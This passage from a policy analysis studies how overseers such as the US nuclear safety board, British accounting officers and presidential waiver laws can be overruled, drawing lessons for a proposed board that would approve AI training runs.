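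The procedure is slow. Even without extensions, the time limits for the draft, the response, the plan and the repair add up to 530 days, or about seventeen months. The secretary can also back out after accepting the board's advice. If he decides that a repair is impracticable because of the budget, or that it would prevent him from meeting the year's requirements for the nuclear stockpile, he reports this to the president and the six committees.

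When a threat is imminent or severe, the Board sends its recommendation to the president and the energy secretary at the same time, with a copy to the defence secretary for information. The energy secretary gives the president his own view. The president then decides whether to accept the recommendation and must promptly tell the committees what he decided and why. The Board publishes its recommendation once the president has received it.

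This is close to the override clause that supporters of an overridable veto want, since a president could not later claim that nobody had warned him. But the dangerous work can continue while he decides, and the only time limit is "promptly". The duties to publish also don't cover classified information, which could include much of what matters at a weapons plant. The Board chooses which route to use, and in 2019 it used the ordinary route even for a warning about an accident that could kill people.

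### The tritium recommendation that the department rejected

DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019–02* (2019) warned of the danger of an "energetic accident" at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the department handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. A later Board letter gives the example of a fire started by an earthquake. As the Department of Energy (2020) summarised it, the recommendation called for better safety programmes and robust controls against very high radiation doses that could cause acute sickness or death in a significant number of people.

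The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2019-2, Safety of the Savannah River Site Tritium Facilities* shows how the procedure worked in one case. The Board wrote to Energy Secretary Rick Perry on 11 June 2019 and published the recommendation eight days later. The department rejected it on 10 September, after the basic 45-day limit but within the 90 days that the Board can allow. The Board reaffirmed its advice on 5 December. The department sent its final refusal on 3 January 2020, one day before the deadline.

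The department gave brief reasons. Gordon-Hagerty, who led the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the weapons, concluded that the department was already providing adequate protection. She wrote that work under way at the site addressed the Board's concerns, so any further response would duplicate it.

Congress had assigned the decision to the energy secretary, but a subordinate, Gordon-Hagerty, signed the letter, which states that it "constitutes the Secretary's final decision". A president could likewise have a subordinate sign an override order unless the clause requires his own signature.

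A second dispute was about whom the Board was meant to protect. Most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors, and the Board feared that the department had rejected its advice for that reason. According to *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020), the department again avoided this legal question when it explained itself to lawmakers. It has apparently conceded the point since then, because a 2026 memo to its field offices describes the Board's mission as including the health and safety of employees and contractors.

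The department's explanation to Congress is dated 12 June 2020, more than five months after the refusal. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication that covers the weapons sites, had reported that the department had three months to send it. The publication also noted that Congress could not make the department accept the recommendation.

The Board kept pursuing the matter by other means. The refusal had rested on Gordon-Hagerty's claim that improvements already planned at the site could make tritium accidents less dangerous. In October 2023 the Board used its power to demand a yearly report on those upgrades, which gave it a way to check the claim. By July 2026 the department had still not sent the report due that April.

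*In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the watchdog group SRS Watch, reports that the department had never before rejected the Board's advice. If that is right, energy secretaries went about three decades without refusing outright, even though the law always allowed them to. Supporters of an overridable veto could fairly cite this as evidence that officials dislike refusing safety advice in public.

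Other explanations are possible. The Board may have held back recommendations that it expected the secretary to refuse, much as government lawyers may hold back weak applications for surveillance warrants. It also does much of its work through less formal letters. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems, ten of which required an answer. GAO found that, as of September 2025, the Board's latest formal recommendation dated from January 2024 and concerned the transport of radioactive materials at Los Alamos. The contractor there had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. A secretary can also avoid refusing advice by accepting it and then doing little about it.

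### Advice accepted and repairs delayed

Recommendation 2020-1 concerned the department's nuclear safety requirements. The department has an implementation plan for it, which the law requires only when the secretary has accepted at least part of the advice. In January 2026 Lee, by then the Board's only member, told Congress that the department was late in delivering what it had promised in the plan, and in April she repeated the complaint to the energy secretary. According to the DNFSB (2026), by July the department had met none of the plan commitments that were due or still outstanding in the first half of the year, on any open recommendation.

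Meanwhile, the department was rewriting the same kind of rules. In March 2026 the Board asked to see proposed changes to the department's nuclear safety standards, and the department did not answer by the April deadline. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. The department described this as a move from following procedures to accountability for performance. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes weakened safety protections and federal oversight of contractors.

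Refusing the tritium recommendation had required two letters with reasons and a report to Congress, while accepting Recommendation 2020-1 required a plan. The department could then miss the plan's deadlines without anyone having to sign a refusal. A president might also find it easier to accept a safety board's conditions for a training run and then neglect them than to override the board. Someone outside the project therefore needs to check that such conditions have been met before work starts.

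The department has also been slow to act on concerns the Board raised by letter. At the Nevada National Security Site, scientists detonate high explosives next to nuclear material about 1,000 feet underground, in experiments designed to stop short of a chain reaction. Officials have known since at least 1989 that geological faults run through the tunnels. An earthquake might topple equipment onto an experiment and set it off. In 2024 the Board warned that nobody had determined whether the faults were active, even though the department planned to expand the laboratory.

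The department replied in December 2024 that the NNSA was developing plans to investigate. In 2026, Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* reported the Board's view that no substantive action had followed. The department says the faults do not meet the criteria for the national database of geologically recent faults.

These examples come from an unusually bad period. The Board told Congress that the department had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades, so the examples are poor evidence of how quickly the department usually made repairs. They do show that the Board has little recourse under the procedure when the department stops cooperating.

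### Limiting what the Board can find out

Officials can avoid having to reject a safety board's advice by keeping the board from seeing a problem. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1 on how its staff should deal with the Board. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuke Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at DOE Weapons Sites* (2018) reported that the order sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, who run the sites day to day. At a public hearing that August, Board staff testified that they had had trouble getting information since May, including material about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at its plutonium facility. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that department officials denied they were changing their approach to safety.

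Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, about nineteen months after the order. It replaced the Board's right to "ready access" with a right to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the secretary had assigned to a facility. It also narrowed the grounds on which the secretary could refuse. GAO later found that the order had wrongly tried to let the department, instead of the Board, decide what access was appropriate. The department revised the order, and in 2022 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Board on how they would work together.

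In this case publicity worked much as supporters of an overridable veto would hope. The Board held a hearing, reporters covered it, and lawmakers changed the statute. But the improvement did not last. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent field offices a memo telling them not to answer any request they believed might be outside the Board's authority, and to refer it to headquarters and the lawyers instead. Site managers who used to send safety reports routinely now had a reason to hold them back until someone approved their release.

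Some restrictions began before the memo. In January 2026 the NNSA confirmed that Board staff could no longer listen to a regular safety call with its sites. The Nevada field office stopped sending them its safety and operations reports, and when it resumed in March, it blacked out material it considered outside the Board's remit. Board staff raised the refusals with the office's lawyer in April, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026).

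The restrictions also stopped a safety review at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Board staff wanted to examine the electrical testers used there, because a stray current in a nuclear explosive could be extremely dangerous. They asked for 33 documents and held two sets of meetings. On 11 March the NNSA paused its support while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. In July the Board reported that it had been unable to do the review.

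The NNSA had also approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two projects at Pantex. When the Board asked for the technical reviews behind them, officials replied that the documents were strictly for internal use, so the Board could not check whether the exemptions were justified.

The Board counted eight explicit refusals in the first half of 2026 and called its difficulties the most significant in its history. It had asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to say by 30 May whether he was formally denying the requests in dispute. He did not reply, so the Board began listing long-overdue requests as "constructive denials". The restrictions were still in dispute in November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board lacked access to schedules of highly hazardous activities and to operational databases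 in Nevada.

Wright avoided making an attributable decision by not answering. Under an overridable veto, the work would stay stopped if the president didn't answer. A safety board for AI would also need a failure to answer its requests for information to count against the project. For example, if the project had not produced a test result by the deadline, the board could treat the test as failed.

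### The department's case against the Board's demands

In the March memo, which the DNFSB (2026) attached to its letter of protest, the department says that the Board can advise but not direct operations, and that the secretary keeps all authority to decide and act. It says its responsibilities are also wider than the Board's, because it must protect the safety and security of weapons, civilian nuclear facilities and non-nuclear sites, and the confidentiality of advice to the president and the secretary. Field offices had complained that Board staff were requesting things beyond their legal remit.

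The memo makes three main claims about that remit. First, the Board may look only at defence nuclear facilities, and a weapons site contains many other buildings. Second, it may evaluate only safety standards already in force, so it has no right to drafts or internal deliberations. Third, its functions do not include the safety of atomic weapons.

The department is right that the Board cannot give orders, and GAO describes the Board's powers the same way. But a right to see documents gives the Board no control over operations. The claim about drafts is weak, because Congress has barred the Board from publicly disclosing "deliberative process information" that it receives, which would make little sense if the Board had no right to receive any. In its claim about weapons, the department leaves out the statute's next sentence, which gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons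 that it needs for its other functions, such as overseeing weapons assembly plants.

The department's best point is about who should settle disputes over jurisdiction. The law grants access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", which, read literally, lets the Board set the limits of its own inquiries. Any agency would worry about an overseer with that power. The department's alternative is worse, because it would let the inspected agency decide what the inspectors may see. A statute could send such disputes to a judge or another neutral official, with a short deadline. It could also let the Board see the documents in the meantime, if its staff have the necessary security clearances.

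The Board's internal problems have also made it harder to respect. Outside assessments in 2018 found that relations among its members were so divisive that people who dealt with the agency questioned whether it could do its job. Staff engagement rose from about 39 out of 100 in a 2017 survey to 70 by 2025. By then the agency had also carried out 36 of the 41 management recommendations that GAO tracked, but the Board had almost no members.

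### Leaving the seats empty

The Board last had all five members in 2017. For much of 2019 to 2023 it had three, the minimum for a quorum. It had no quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and it fell to two members in January 2025. The vacancies persisted under presidents of both parties, so they are not by themselves evidence of a plan to weaken the Board. Nominating and confirming a member can take more than a year even when the White House wants to fill the seat.

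The rules on terms make the shortage worse. Each five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so a delay in filling the seat shortens the next member's time in office. The most recently confirmed member took office almost two years into her term and cannot serve a second one. After the trouble between members, Congress also changed the rules for 2020 so that members can stay on after their terms end only if they are needed to preserve a quorum. When acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended in October 2025, there was no quorum to preserve, so he had to leave. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that this left Patricia Lee as the only member.

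The Board can still make recommendations for a year after losing its quorum, and it issued the Los Alamos one during the first gap. Once the year ended, GAO warned, it could offer only "non-binding advice". The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the power to recommend would lapse by January unless the government filled the seats. A campaign notice in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) shows that the Board still had one member in August 2026. The secretary was always free to reject the Board's recommendations, so the lapse only relieved him of the duty to answer them in public.

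Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the state of the Board made no difference to their daily dealings with it. By April 2026 the Board was complaining that some career officials had blamed the department's failure to respond on the Board's lack of a quorum. The law requires the department to cooperate whether or not the Board has a quorum, but an agency with one member is in a weaker position to insist on its rights.

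The Board's staff have kept working. Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to demand reports from the department, according to ExchangeMonitor. In October 2026 radioactive material caught fire inside a safety enclosure at Savannah River and burned for 45 minutes. The Board's report disclosed that the extinguisher had failed and that some emergency responders could not get through security because their badges lacked the right markings, according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. The NNSA said it was reviewing its emergency plans. The public still learns about accidents from the Board's reports, but the Board can no longer issue recommendations that the secretary must accept or reject.

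A president who leaves seats empty doesn't have to sign an order, give reasons or tell Congress, and he can blame the Senate. Vacancies help him because the weapons plants can operate without the Board's approval. Vacancies would hinder him on the AGI board that Hastings-Woodhouse modelled partly on this one, because no training run could start without enough members to approve it. The president would want to fill those seats quickly, and the Senate would have to watch for nominees chosen because they would approve training runs.

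## Written ministerial directions in the British government

In Britain, a minister who wants to spend public money against the formal objection of the department's most senior official must give a written order, called a ministerial direction. This system covers spending rather than physical danger, but it is closer to an overridable veto than the American nuclear board's advice is, because the official may not go ahead until the minister gives the order.

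### How the procedure works

Every department has an accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how it uses public money. This is usually the permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs the department under the minister. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires accounting officers to check significant proposals against four standards:

- regularity: the spending has a sufficient legal basis and the approval of Parliament and the Treasury;
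- propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects commitments made to Parliament;
- value for money: it is good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing;
- feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately, on time and with the resources it has.

If a proposal fails a standard, the officer first looks for a way to change the proposal. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to continue, the officer must ask the department's senior minister for a written direction and say which standard the proposal fails. Once the senior minister gives the direction, the officer must follow it "without further ado".

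The officer must also promptly send the papers to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, and to the committee of MPs that follows the department. Copies go to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The department then publishes both letters online, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. The government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, dates this presumption of publication to 2011. An older version of the rules, which the Treasury quoted in a parliamentary answer, let departments wait until their next annual report.

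The Institute for Government, a think tank, says the official then implements the decision "but the minister bears responsibility for it". A direction cannot make unlawful spending lawful. According to HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026), it also leaves the official's judgement unchanged, and the official must still try to bring the spending up to standard as soon as possible. If things get worse, the official may need to ask for a further direction.

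Several of these rules would suit an override clause for a president. The senior minister must normally give the direction personally, whereas a subordinate signed the American energy secretary's refusal of the tritium recommendation. The direction must identify the spending it covers, so a minister cannot issue one order to cover everything in a crisis. A minister also cannot disable the check by leaving the official's post empty, because every public body must have an accounting officer available at short notice, and a deputy takes over if the officer is away.

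The rules impose no waiting period, however, and the minister might not write the reasons personally. *Ministerial Directions – Examples*, a guide for readers interested in the civil service, explains that the letters follow a period of discussion and that officials draft the minister's reply. In one of its examples, officials asked the business secretary, Vince Cable, in early 2015 for a direction to make a payment to Hatfield Colliery, a Yorkshire coal mine threatened with closure. A general election was near and the mine was in the opposition leader's constituency, so Cable had political reasons to consider that a value-for-money test would not cover.

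### How often ministers give directions

Smith (2000), answering for the Treasury in Parliament, gave the number of directions for each year from 1990. O'Neill's *Government Departments* (2015) gave a total for the decade to 2015. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) gave the figures for 2018 to 2020. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 26 directions in England between 2020 and October 2022. Since 19 were issued in 2020, about seven came between January 2021 and October 2022.

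| Period | Directions |
|---|---|
| January 2021 to October 2022 | about 7 |
| 2020 | 19 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2005 to 2015 | 27 in total |
| 2000, to July | 1 |
| 1999 | 5 |
| 1998 | 5 |
| 1997 | 2 |
| 1996 | 0 |
| 1995 | 5 |
| 1994 | 0 |
| 1993 | 1 |
| 1992 | 4 |
| 1991 | 2 |
| 1990 | 1 |

The earliest figures may be too low because, until December 1994, departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on propriety and regularity, not those on value for money (Hansard, 1999). Jones (2024), in *Ministerial Powers*, told Parliament that the government had published no directions between 6 July and late November 2024, though the official list has entries for every year from 2018 to 2026.

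British ministers usually override their accounting officers only a few times a year across central government. Durrant (2021), of the Institute for Government, writes that ministers warned by their accounting officers will normally pursue other options. If he is right, the procedure mainly affects plans that never reach a formal request, as supporters of an overridable veto would predict.

Officials may also be too reluctant to ask for a direction. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, called a direction the "nuclear option", according to Civil Service World. The permanent secretary must keep working with the minister afterwards, and an official who often refuses may damage their career. The government published no directions from 2011 to 2014. It seems unlikely that every large programme in those years was good value, and in 2016 the National Audit Office criticised the weak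 incentives for accounting officers to challenge ministers.

Counting directions cannot settle which explanation matters more, but the Treasury now requires departments to publish some evidence that could help. When an accounting officer approves a major project, the department must publish a summary of the officer's assessment against the four standards. Officers may also publish a summary, or write to the Public Accounts Committee, when they have not asked for a direction but the risks remain high. An AI safety board could publish similar summaries for training runs it allowed despite serious doubts, so that outsiders could examine those decisions as well as its refusals.

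A large number of directions is just as hard to interpret. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide ‘statutory cover’* reports that before Britain left the European Union, the Treasury told permanent secretaries to seek directions for preparations that Parliament had not yet authorised, so a request did not necessarily mean that an official thought the plan was bad. In 2020 most directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, when officials had little time to check for fraud or waste. Durrant thought the rise was understandable but warned that directions should not become a habit.

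In Westminster they apparently did not, since the numbers fell quickly after 2020. Northern Ireland is a more worrying case. Its ministers issued 69 directions between January 2020 and October 2022, covering about £1.9 billion, compared with 36 in the previous two decades. Fifty-one of the 69 were responses to the pandemic. One business support scheme needed five directions, four of them to extend it. In the last three days of March 2021, just before the financial year ended, ministers issued eleven directions for about £250 million of spending. One of them approved £177.9 million for schemes meant to use up the year's remaining pandemic money.

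Ministers there also gave more directions on matters unrelated to the pandemic, about nine a year, up from two or three. Part of that increase came from the collapse of Northern Ireland's government in February 2022, which left departments without an agreed budget. Excluding directions that officials requested because the money might not be available, the average was about five a year, still roughly twice the old rate. That is consistent with habituation, but two unusual years are not enough to prove it.

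An extra approval did not prevent the increase in Northern Ireland, where a minister's direction normally takes effect only after the finance minister or the whole Executive, the devolved cabinet, has agreed to it. In 2007 the finance department refused to approve £7.14 million for runway safety works at City of Derry Airport, but in 2011 the Executive approved £8.6 million for the same purpose. The extra approval may add little if those giving it also want the money spent. Ministers in Scotland and Wales issued no directions about the pandemic, so the pandemic alone cannot explain Northern Ireland's numbers.

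The Northern Ireland Audit Office notes that a request for a direction can show an official's strength in upholding the rules, or an aversion to risk that leads the official to pass responsibility to a minister. It also reports that permanent secretaries believe they could not have released urgently needed funds without the procedure. The assembly's public accounts committee identified no inappropriate directions among those it had examined by the end of its 2017–2022 term.

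### The Pergau dam

In 1989 Margaret Thatcher offered Malaysia aid towards a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river. The two governments had recently been negotiating a large arms deal, and the link between the aid and the deal later became a scandal. Economists at the Overseas Development Administration, which ran British aid, concluded that the dam was a poor investment because Malaysia could get electricity more cheaply from gas.

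Sir Tim Lankester, the administration's permanent secretary, advised in writing in February 1991 that the project was uneconomic and that he could not support it as a use of aid money. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, approved it the same month because he believed that withdrawing a British prime minister's promise would harm relations and trade with Malaysia. The government signed the financing agreement that July, at an expected cost to the aid budget of £234 million.

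The public learned of Lankester's objection in October 1993, when the National Audit Office reported on the dam. The Public Accounts Committee questioned him in January 1994, and the Foreign Affairs Committee held its own inquiry, which also examined the arms deal. The World Development Movement, a campaign group, then took Hurd to court. In November 1994 the High Court ruled that his decision to fund the dam was unlawful. The law allowed him to spend aid money to promote development, and the judges held that the project was too economically unsound to qualify.

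Lankester had objected on economic grounds, but his advice helped the campaigners' legal case because they could use it to show that the foreign secretary's own experts had told him about the dam's defects before he approved it. Without that record, the government could have argued that the economics looked better at the time. The case is strong evidence that a written objection can make a later review more effective, especially when an independent auditor can publish its contents.

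The review came too late to stop the dam, and the government honoured its promise to Malaysia with money from outside the aid budget. The longer-term effects were greater. In 1997 Labour ended the scheme that had combined aid with support for British exports, and a 2002 law made reducing poverty the central purpose of British aid. In December 1994, a month after the ruling, the Treasury began requiring departments to report value-for-money directions. The timing suggests that the affair helped to prompt this requirement.

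### Kids Company

Kids Company was a London charity that worked with vulnerable children. Its founder, Camila Batmanghelidjh, had supporters in several governments, including Prime Minister David Cameron. In 2015 the charity was running out of money and asked for another £3 million to pay for a restructuring.

On Friday 26 June Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, wrote that he did not think the grant would be value for money. The charity had already received a large grant that spring, and he doubted that it would keep to the conditions of a new one. On Monday the ministers responsible, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, directed him to pay. They argued that a smaller, reorganised charity deserved a last chance, since a sudden closure could harm the children who relied on it. They attached conditions to the grant, including a change of leadership.

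The Cabinet Office paid the money on 30 July, and the charity closed on 5 August. By then journalists had reported the disagreement, and both letters were public. Within three months the National Audit Office had published an investigation that found the charity had received at least £42 million in government grants. Officials had repeatedly expressed concerns about its finances, but each time the government had given it more money. Two committees of MPs also held inquiries, and one warned ministers not to let charities exploit their access to government.

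The record allowed a much faster review than in the Pergau case, but the £3 million was a small part of the total. Most of the money had been paid without a direction, under accounting officers who either thought the grants acceptable or did not press their objections. A safety board could make a similar mistake by approving a series of training runs with mild reservations and refusing only the last.

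The charity's collapse also doesn't prove that Heaton was right and the ministers wrong. It closed soon after the police began investigating allegations of abuse, an investigation they later dropped. In 2021 a High Court judge rejected an attempt to ban Batmanghelidjh and the former trustees from running companies. She thought the restructuring would probably have succeeded without the allegations. The letters remain useful because they record what each side knew in June 2015, before any of this happened.

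### The Rwanda asylum scheme

In April 2022 the government planned to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would consider their claims. They had arrived in Britain irregularly, many in small boats across the English Channel, and ministers hoped the plan would deter others from making the crossing.

Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, wrote to the home secretary, Priti Patel, on 13 April. He said there was not enough evidence that the scheme would deter enough people to be value for money, though he added that it might. Patel gave the direction the same day. She thought it would be wrong to delay a policy that could save lives and hurt smuggling gangs because nobody could model its effect precisely. The government announced the scheme on 14 April and published the letters two days later.

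The speed suggests that her department had settled the matter before Rycroft wrote, which fits the description of the letters as a formal record of earlier discussions. His request probably gave her no new information, and she had no time to look for any. A compulsory wait would at least have let outsiders read his objection before the government publicly committed itself.

Early publication gave critics an authoritative statement of the scheme's main weakness. MPs and peers quoted Rycroft's doubts as the costs grew, and the National Audit Office set out the payments in 2024. Publication also drew attention to the procedure. Within days, the personal blog post *Ministerial Directions* (rapidminernotes, 2022) noted that the media were asking how often ministers gave such directions.

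The letter played little part in stopping the scheme. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the scheme unlawful because Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they would be in danger. The judges relied on evidence about Rwanda's asylum system, not Rycroft's concern about value for money. Parliament then passed a law declaring Rwanda safe, and a new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024. By then Britain had paid Rwanda £290 million, and four people had gone there, all voluntarily.

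### Whether ministers paid a price

None of the ministers in these cases lost office for giving a direction. Hurd remained foreign secretary until 1995. Letwin stayed in the cabinet until a new prime minister replaced him in 2016, and Hancock became culture secretary in 2018. Patel left the Home Office in September 2022 because the prime minister had changed, and her successors continued the scheme. Critics can reasonably say that responsibility passed to these ministers with little consequence for them.

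But these are only the cases in which ministers chose to sign. A minister who expects a direction to be politically ruinous will usually drop or change the plan, so there is no direction to study. The mild consequences for Hurd and the others are therefore poor evidence of how strongly the procedure deters their colleagues. These cases do show that it can be a weak deterrent when the minister has the prime minister's support, as with Rwanda, or is keeping a predecessor's promise, as with Pergau. A similar procedure might also do little to deter a president who cared strongly about a training run.

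Another complaint is that directions protect officials more than taxpayers. According to an explanation in Civil Service World, permanent secretaries seek directions as "protection for them when they appear in front of a [select] committee". This can be an advantage, because it gives a cautious official a personal reason to insist on a written order, which then has to reach Parliament. Without that protection, Lankester might have had more reason to keep his doubts vague. But officials may also ask for directions to protect themselves when they should be improving the plan. To reduce this risk, they have a duty to look for changes first and to keep trying after the minister has signed.

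Secrecy is harder to deal with. In *Ministerial Powers*, Murray (2026) declined to tell Parliament whether ministers had given any confidential directions since July 2024, because the government does not publish information about them. HM Treasury explained in another answer that the accounting officer must still show the papers to the chairs of the two committees and say when publication should become possible. This gives a few elected people outside the government a chance to object. But the public cannot find out how many confidential directions there are, so it cannot tell whether they are becoming routine. For a secret AI project, Congress could require the White House to publish the number of overrides each year while keeping their contents classified.

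A permanent secretary can also request a direction from the head of government. In February 2026 Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, asked the prime minister for a direction on the terms of the outgoing Cabinet Secretary's departure. He gave it, and the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary* (2026) contains both letters, which give their reasons. Boris Johnson received a similar request in 2020 about a payment of roughly £250,000. In both cases an official who worked under the prime minister made him put his name to the decision.

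## Waivers signed by US presidents

British ministers give only a few directions a year, and each usually concerns a new problem. Under some American laws, the president faces the same decision on a schedule, so these laws are a better test of whether overrides get easier with repetition. They differ from a safety veto because the president sets aside a rule that Congress wrote, and there may be no expert board that has studied the case and refused.

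### The Jerusalem embassy

In October 1995 Congress voted to move the American embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem by 31 May 1999. The bill passed 93 to 5 in the Senate and 374 to 37 in the House, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Congress & the Middle East*. If the embassy had not opened by the deadline, the State Department could spend only half of its budget for buildings abroad. U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 45* lets the president suspend that limit for six months if he determines that national security requires it and tells Congress in advance. He can renew the suspension each time it runs out.

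President Bill Clinton feared that the move would damage peace talks between Israel and the Palestinians. He let the bill become law without signing it, and his White House said he would use the waiver. Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy on Jerusalem* records that Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all waived the limit every six months from 1999. The first three totals below are based on that record.

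| President | Period | Waivers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | June 1999 to December 2000 | 4 |
| Bush | June 2001 to December 2008 | 16 |
| Obama | June 2009 to December 2016 | 16 |
| Trump | June 2017 to December 2018 | 4 |

The waivers did what the presidents wanted, keeping the embassy in Tel Aviv for almost nineteen years after the deadline without the State Department losing its building money. The orders are a poor guide to how much thought went into them, because the president gave his reasons to Congress in a separate report. They look routine, and an earlier waiver reproduced in JURIST's *Suspension of Limitations Under the Jerusalem Embassy Act* opens with the same words as the one from December 2018.

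Signing the waivers seems to have done the presidents little political harm. Bush promised during the 2000 campaign to start moving the embassy as soon as he took office. He instead signed a waiver putting off the move twice a year for eight years, and voters re-elected him in 2004. This counts against the idea that a broken promise and a public signature will restrain a president.

The embassy waivers are weaker evidence of habituation. Clinton was ready to sign a waiver before the law took effect, so there is no sign that the early waivers were harder to sign than the later ones. Three presidents with different politics may have thought, each time, that moving the embassy was a bad idea.

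The renewal date did matter once. Trump had also promised to move the embassy, and he signed his first waiver in June 2017. When the next one was due that December, he recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital and ordered the State Department to prepare the move. He still signed the waiver, because no building was ready. He might well have done this without the law, but the deadline gave supporters of the move a fixed date to press him.

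The waivers continued after the embassy opened in Jerusalem in May 2018 because the law also required an official residence for the ambassador there, as Jewish Virtual Library's *After Recognition Trump Required to Use Waiver to Delay Moving Embassy* explains. The president was still declaring that national security required a suspension when the residence was the only remaining problem.

### Military aid to governments that use child soldiers

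Under the Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008, the secretary of state publishes a yearly list of governments whose forces recruit or use child soldiers, or that support armed groups that do. In the following fiscal year, listed governments cannot receive several kinds of American military aid and arms sales, including training, money to buy weapons, surplus equipment and licences to buy from American companies.

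The president can waive all or part of the ban for a country if he determines that doing so is in the national interest. He must notify the relevant congressional committees, justify the waiver to them and publish the decision. Since a 2019 amendment, he must also certify to Congress that the country's rulers are taking "effective and continuing steps" to deal with the problem. The same amendment requires the State Department to report each year on the waivers, the reasons for them and the amount of aid involved, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute that tracks the law.

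The table shows some of the decisions and leaves out permissions for Russia that concern only the International Space Station. The countries for 2013 come partly from Common Dreams' *Obama Quietly Okays Military Aid to Countries That Use Child Soldiers* (2013), those for 2022 from Military Times' *US cuts military funding to 7 countries for use of child soldiers* (2022), and most of the rest from the published orders, such as the White House's *Presidential Determination and Certification With Respect to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2020). "Congo" is the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

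| Decision | Signed by | Waived in full | Waived in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | Chad, Congo, Sudan, Yemen | None |
| 2013 | Obama | Chad, South Sudan, Yemen | Congo, Somalia |
| 2019 | Trump | Afghanistan, Iraq | Congo and others |
| 2020 | Trump | Afghanistan, Cameroon, Iraq, Libya, Nigeria | Congo and others |
| 2022 | Biden | None | Central African Republic, Congo, Somalia, Yemen |
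| 2024 | Biden | None | Cameroon, Central African Republic, Congo, Libya, Somalia, Yemen |
| August 2025 | Trump | Turkey | None |
| March 2026 | Secretary of State | Ethiopia, Libya | Congo, Somalia, Syria, Yemen |

The Stimson Center's *Data and Trends* estimates that presidents waived the ban on more than $7 billion of arms sales and aid over 14 years, about 97% of everything the law covered. An earlier Stimson review, *U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, put the total for the first five years at nearly $1 billion. If the two estimates count the same things, the yearly average rose from about $200 million in those five years to well over $600 million in the next nine.

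Stimson assembled the 97% figure from public budget documents and calls it an approximation. It covers only aid that officials had planned or approved. If officials don't request money because they expect the ban to block it, the 3% withheld understates the law's effect, much as a count of refused warrants misses the applications that lawyers never make.

In 2022 President Biden issued no full waivers, the first time in ten years that a president had issued none, and seven of the twelve listed countries got no waiver at all. Waivers have therefore not become steadily easier. The change came soon after Congress tightened the law and Stimson began to publish totals, but it also followed a change of president.

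The seven were Afghanistan, Burma, Iraq, Mali, South Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. The US government had little wish to arm the Taliban, Burma's military rulers or the governments of Syria and Venezuela, so refusing them was easy. Partial waivers can also allow substantial aid. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Stops Funding Some Militaries Using Child Soldiers* (2022), at least $234 million in aid would still go to four of the listed countries in the next year.

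### Whether withholding aid changed an army's conduct

Congo is the best example in the law's favor. After the United States said it would stop training some Congolese battalions, the government signed a United Nations plan to end its recruitment of children. Human Rights Watch reports that the UN documented only a handful of cases of recruitment by government forces in the following decade. The UN and other donors had also been pressing Congo, so the American decision may be only part of the reason. Congo was still among the 14 countries on the 2026 list, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, but a country can also be listed because of armed groups that its government supports.

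By contrast, Somalia received waivers ten years in a row, which allowed more than $2 billion of military aid. In 2021, the UN documented 135 cases of recruitment by the Somali army and police. A weak government fighting an insurgency might have had trouble stopping recruitment even if the United States had cut off its aid, but Somalia had no reason to fear losing that aid.

Evidence from two countries is too limited to show how well the law would work without waivers, but it does suggest that the people a rule is meant to influence can get used to waivers, as can the leader who signs them. The Stimson Center's *Waiving Away the Problem* says the law is meant to give governments an incentive to stop using child soldiers, and that incentive disappears once they can count on the waiver.

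### A lower signature and a later list

On 4 August 2025, Trump delegated the yearly decision on child soldiers waivers to the secretary of state, along with the certification and the notice to Congress, in the White House's *Delegation of Authority Under Section 404(c) of the Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2025). The president therefore no longer had to sign the decision himself. An earlier secretary of state had already issued a partial waiver for Mali under a similar delegation.

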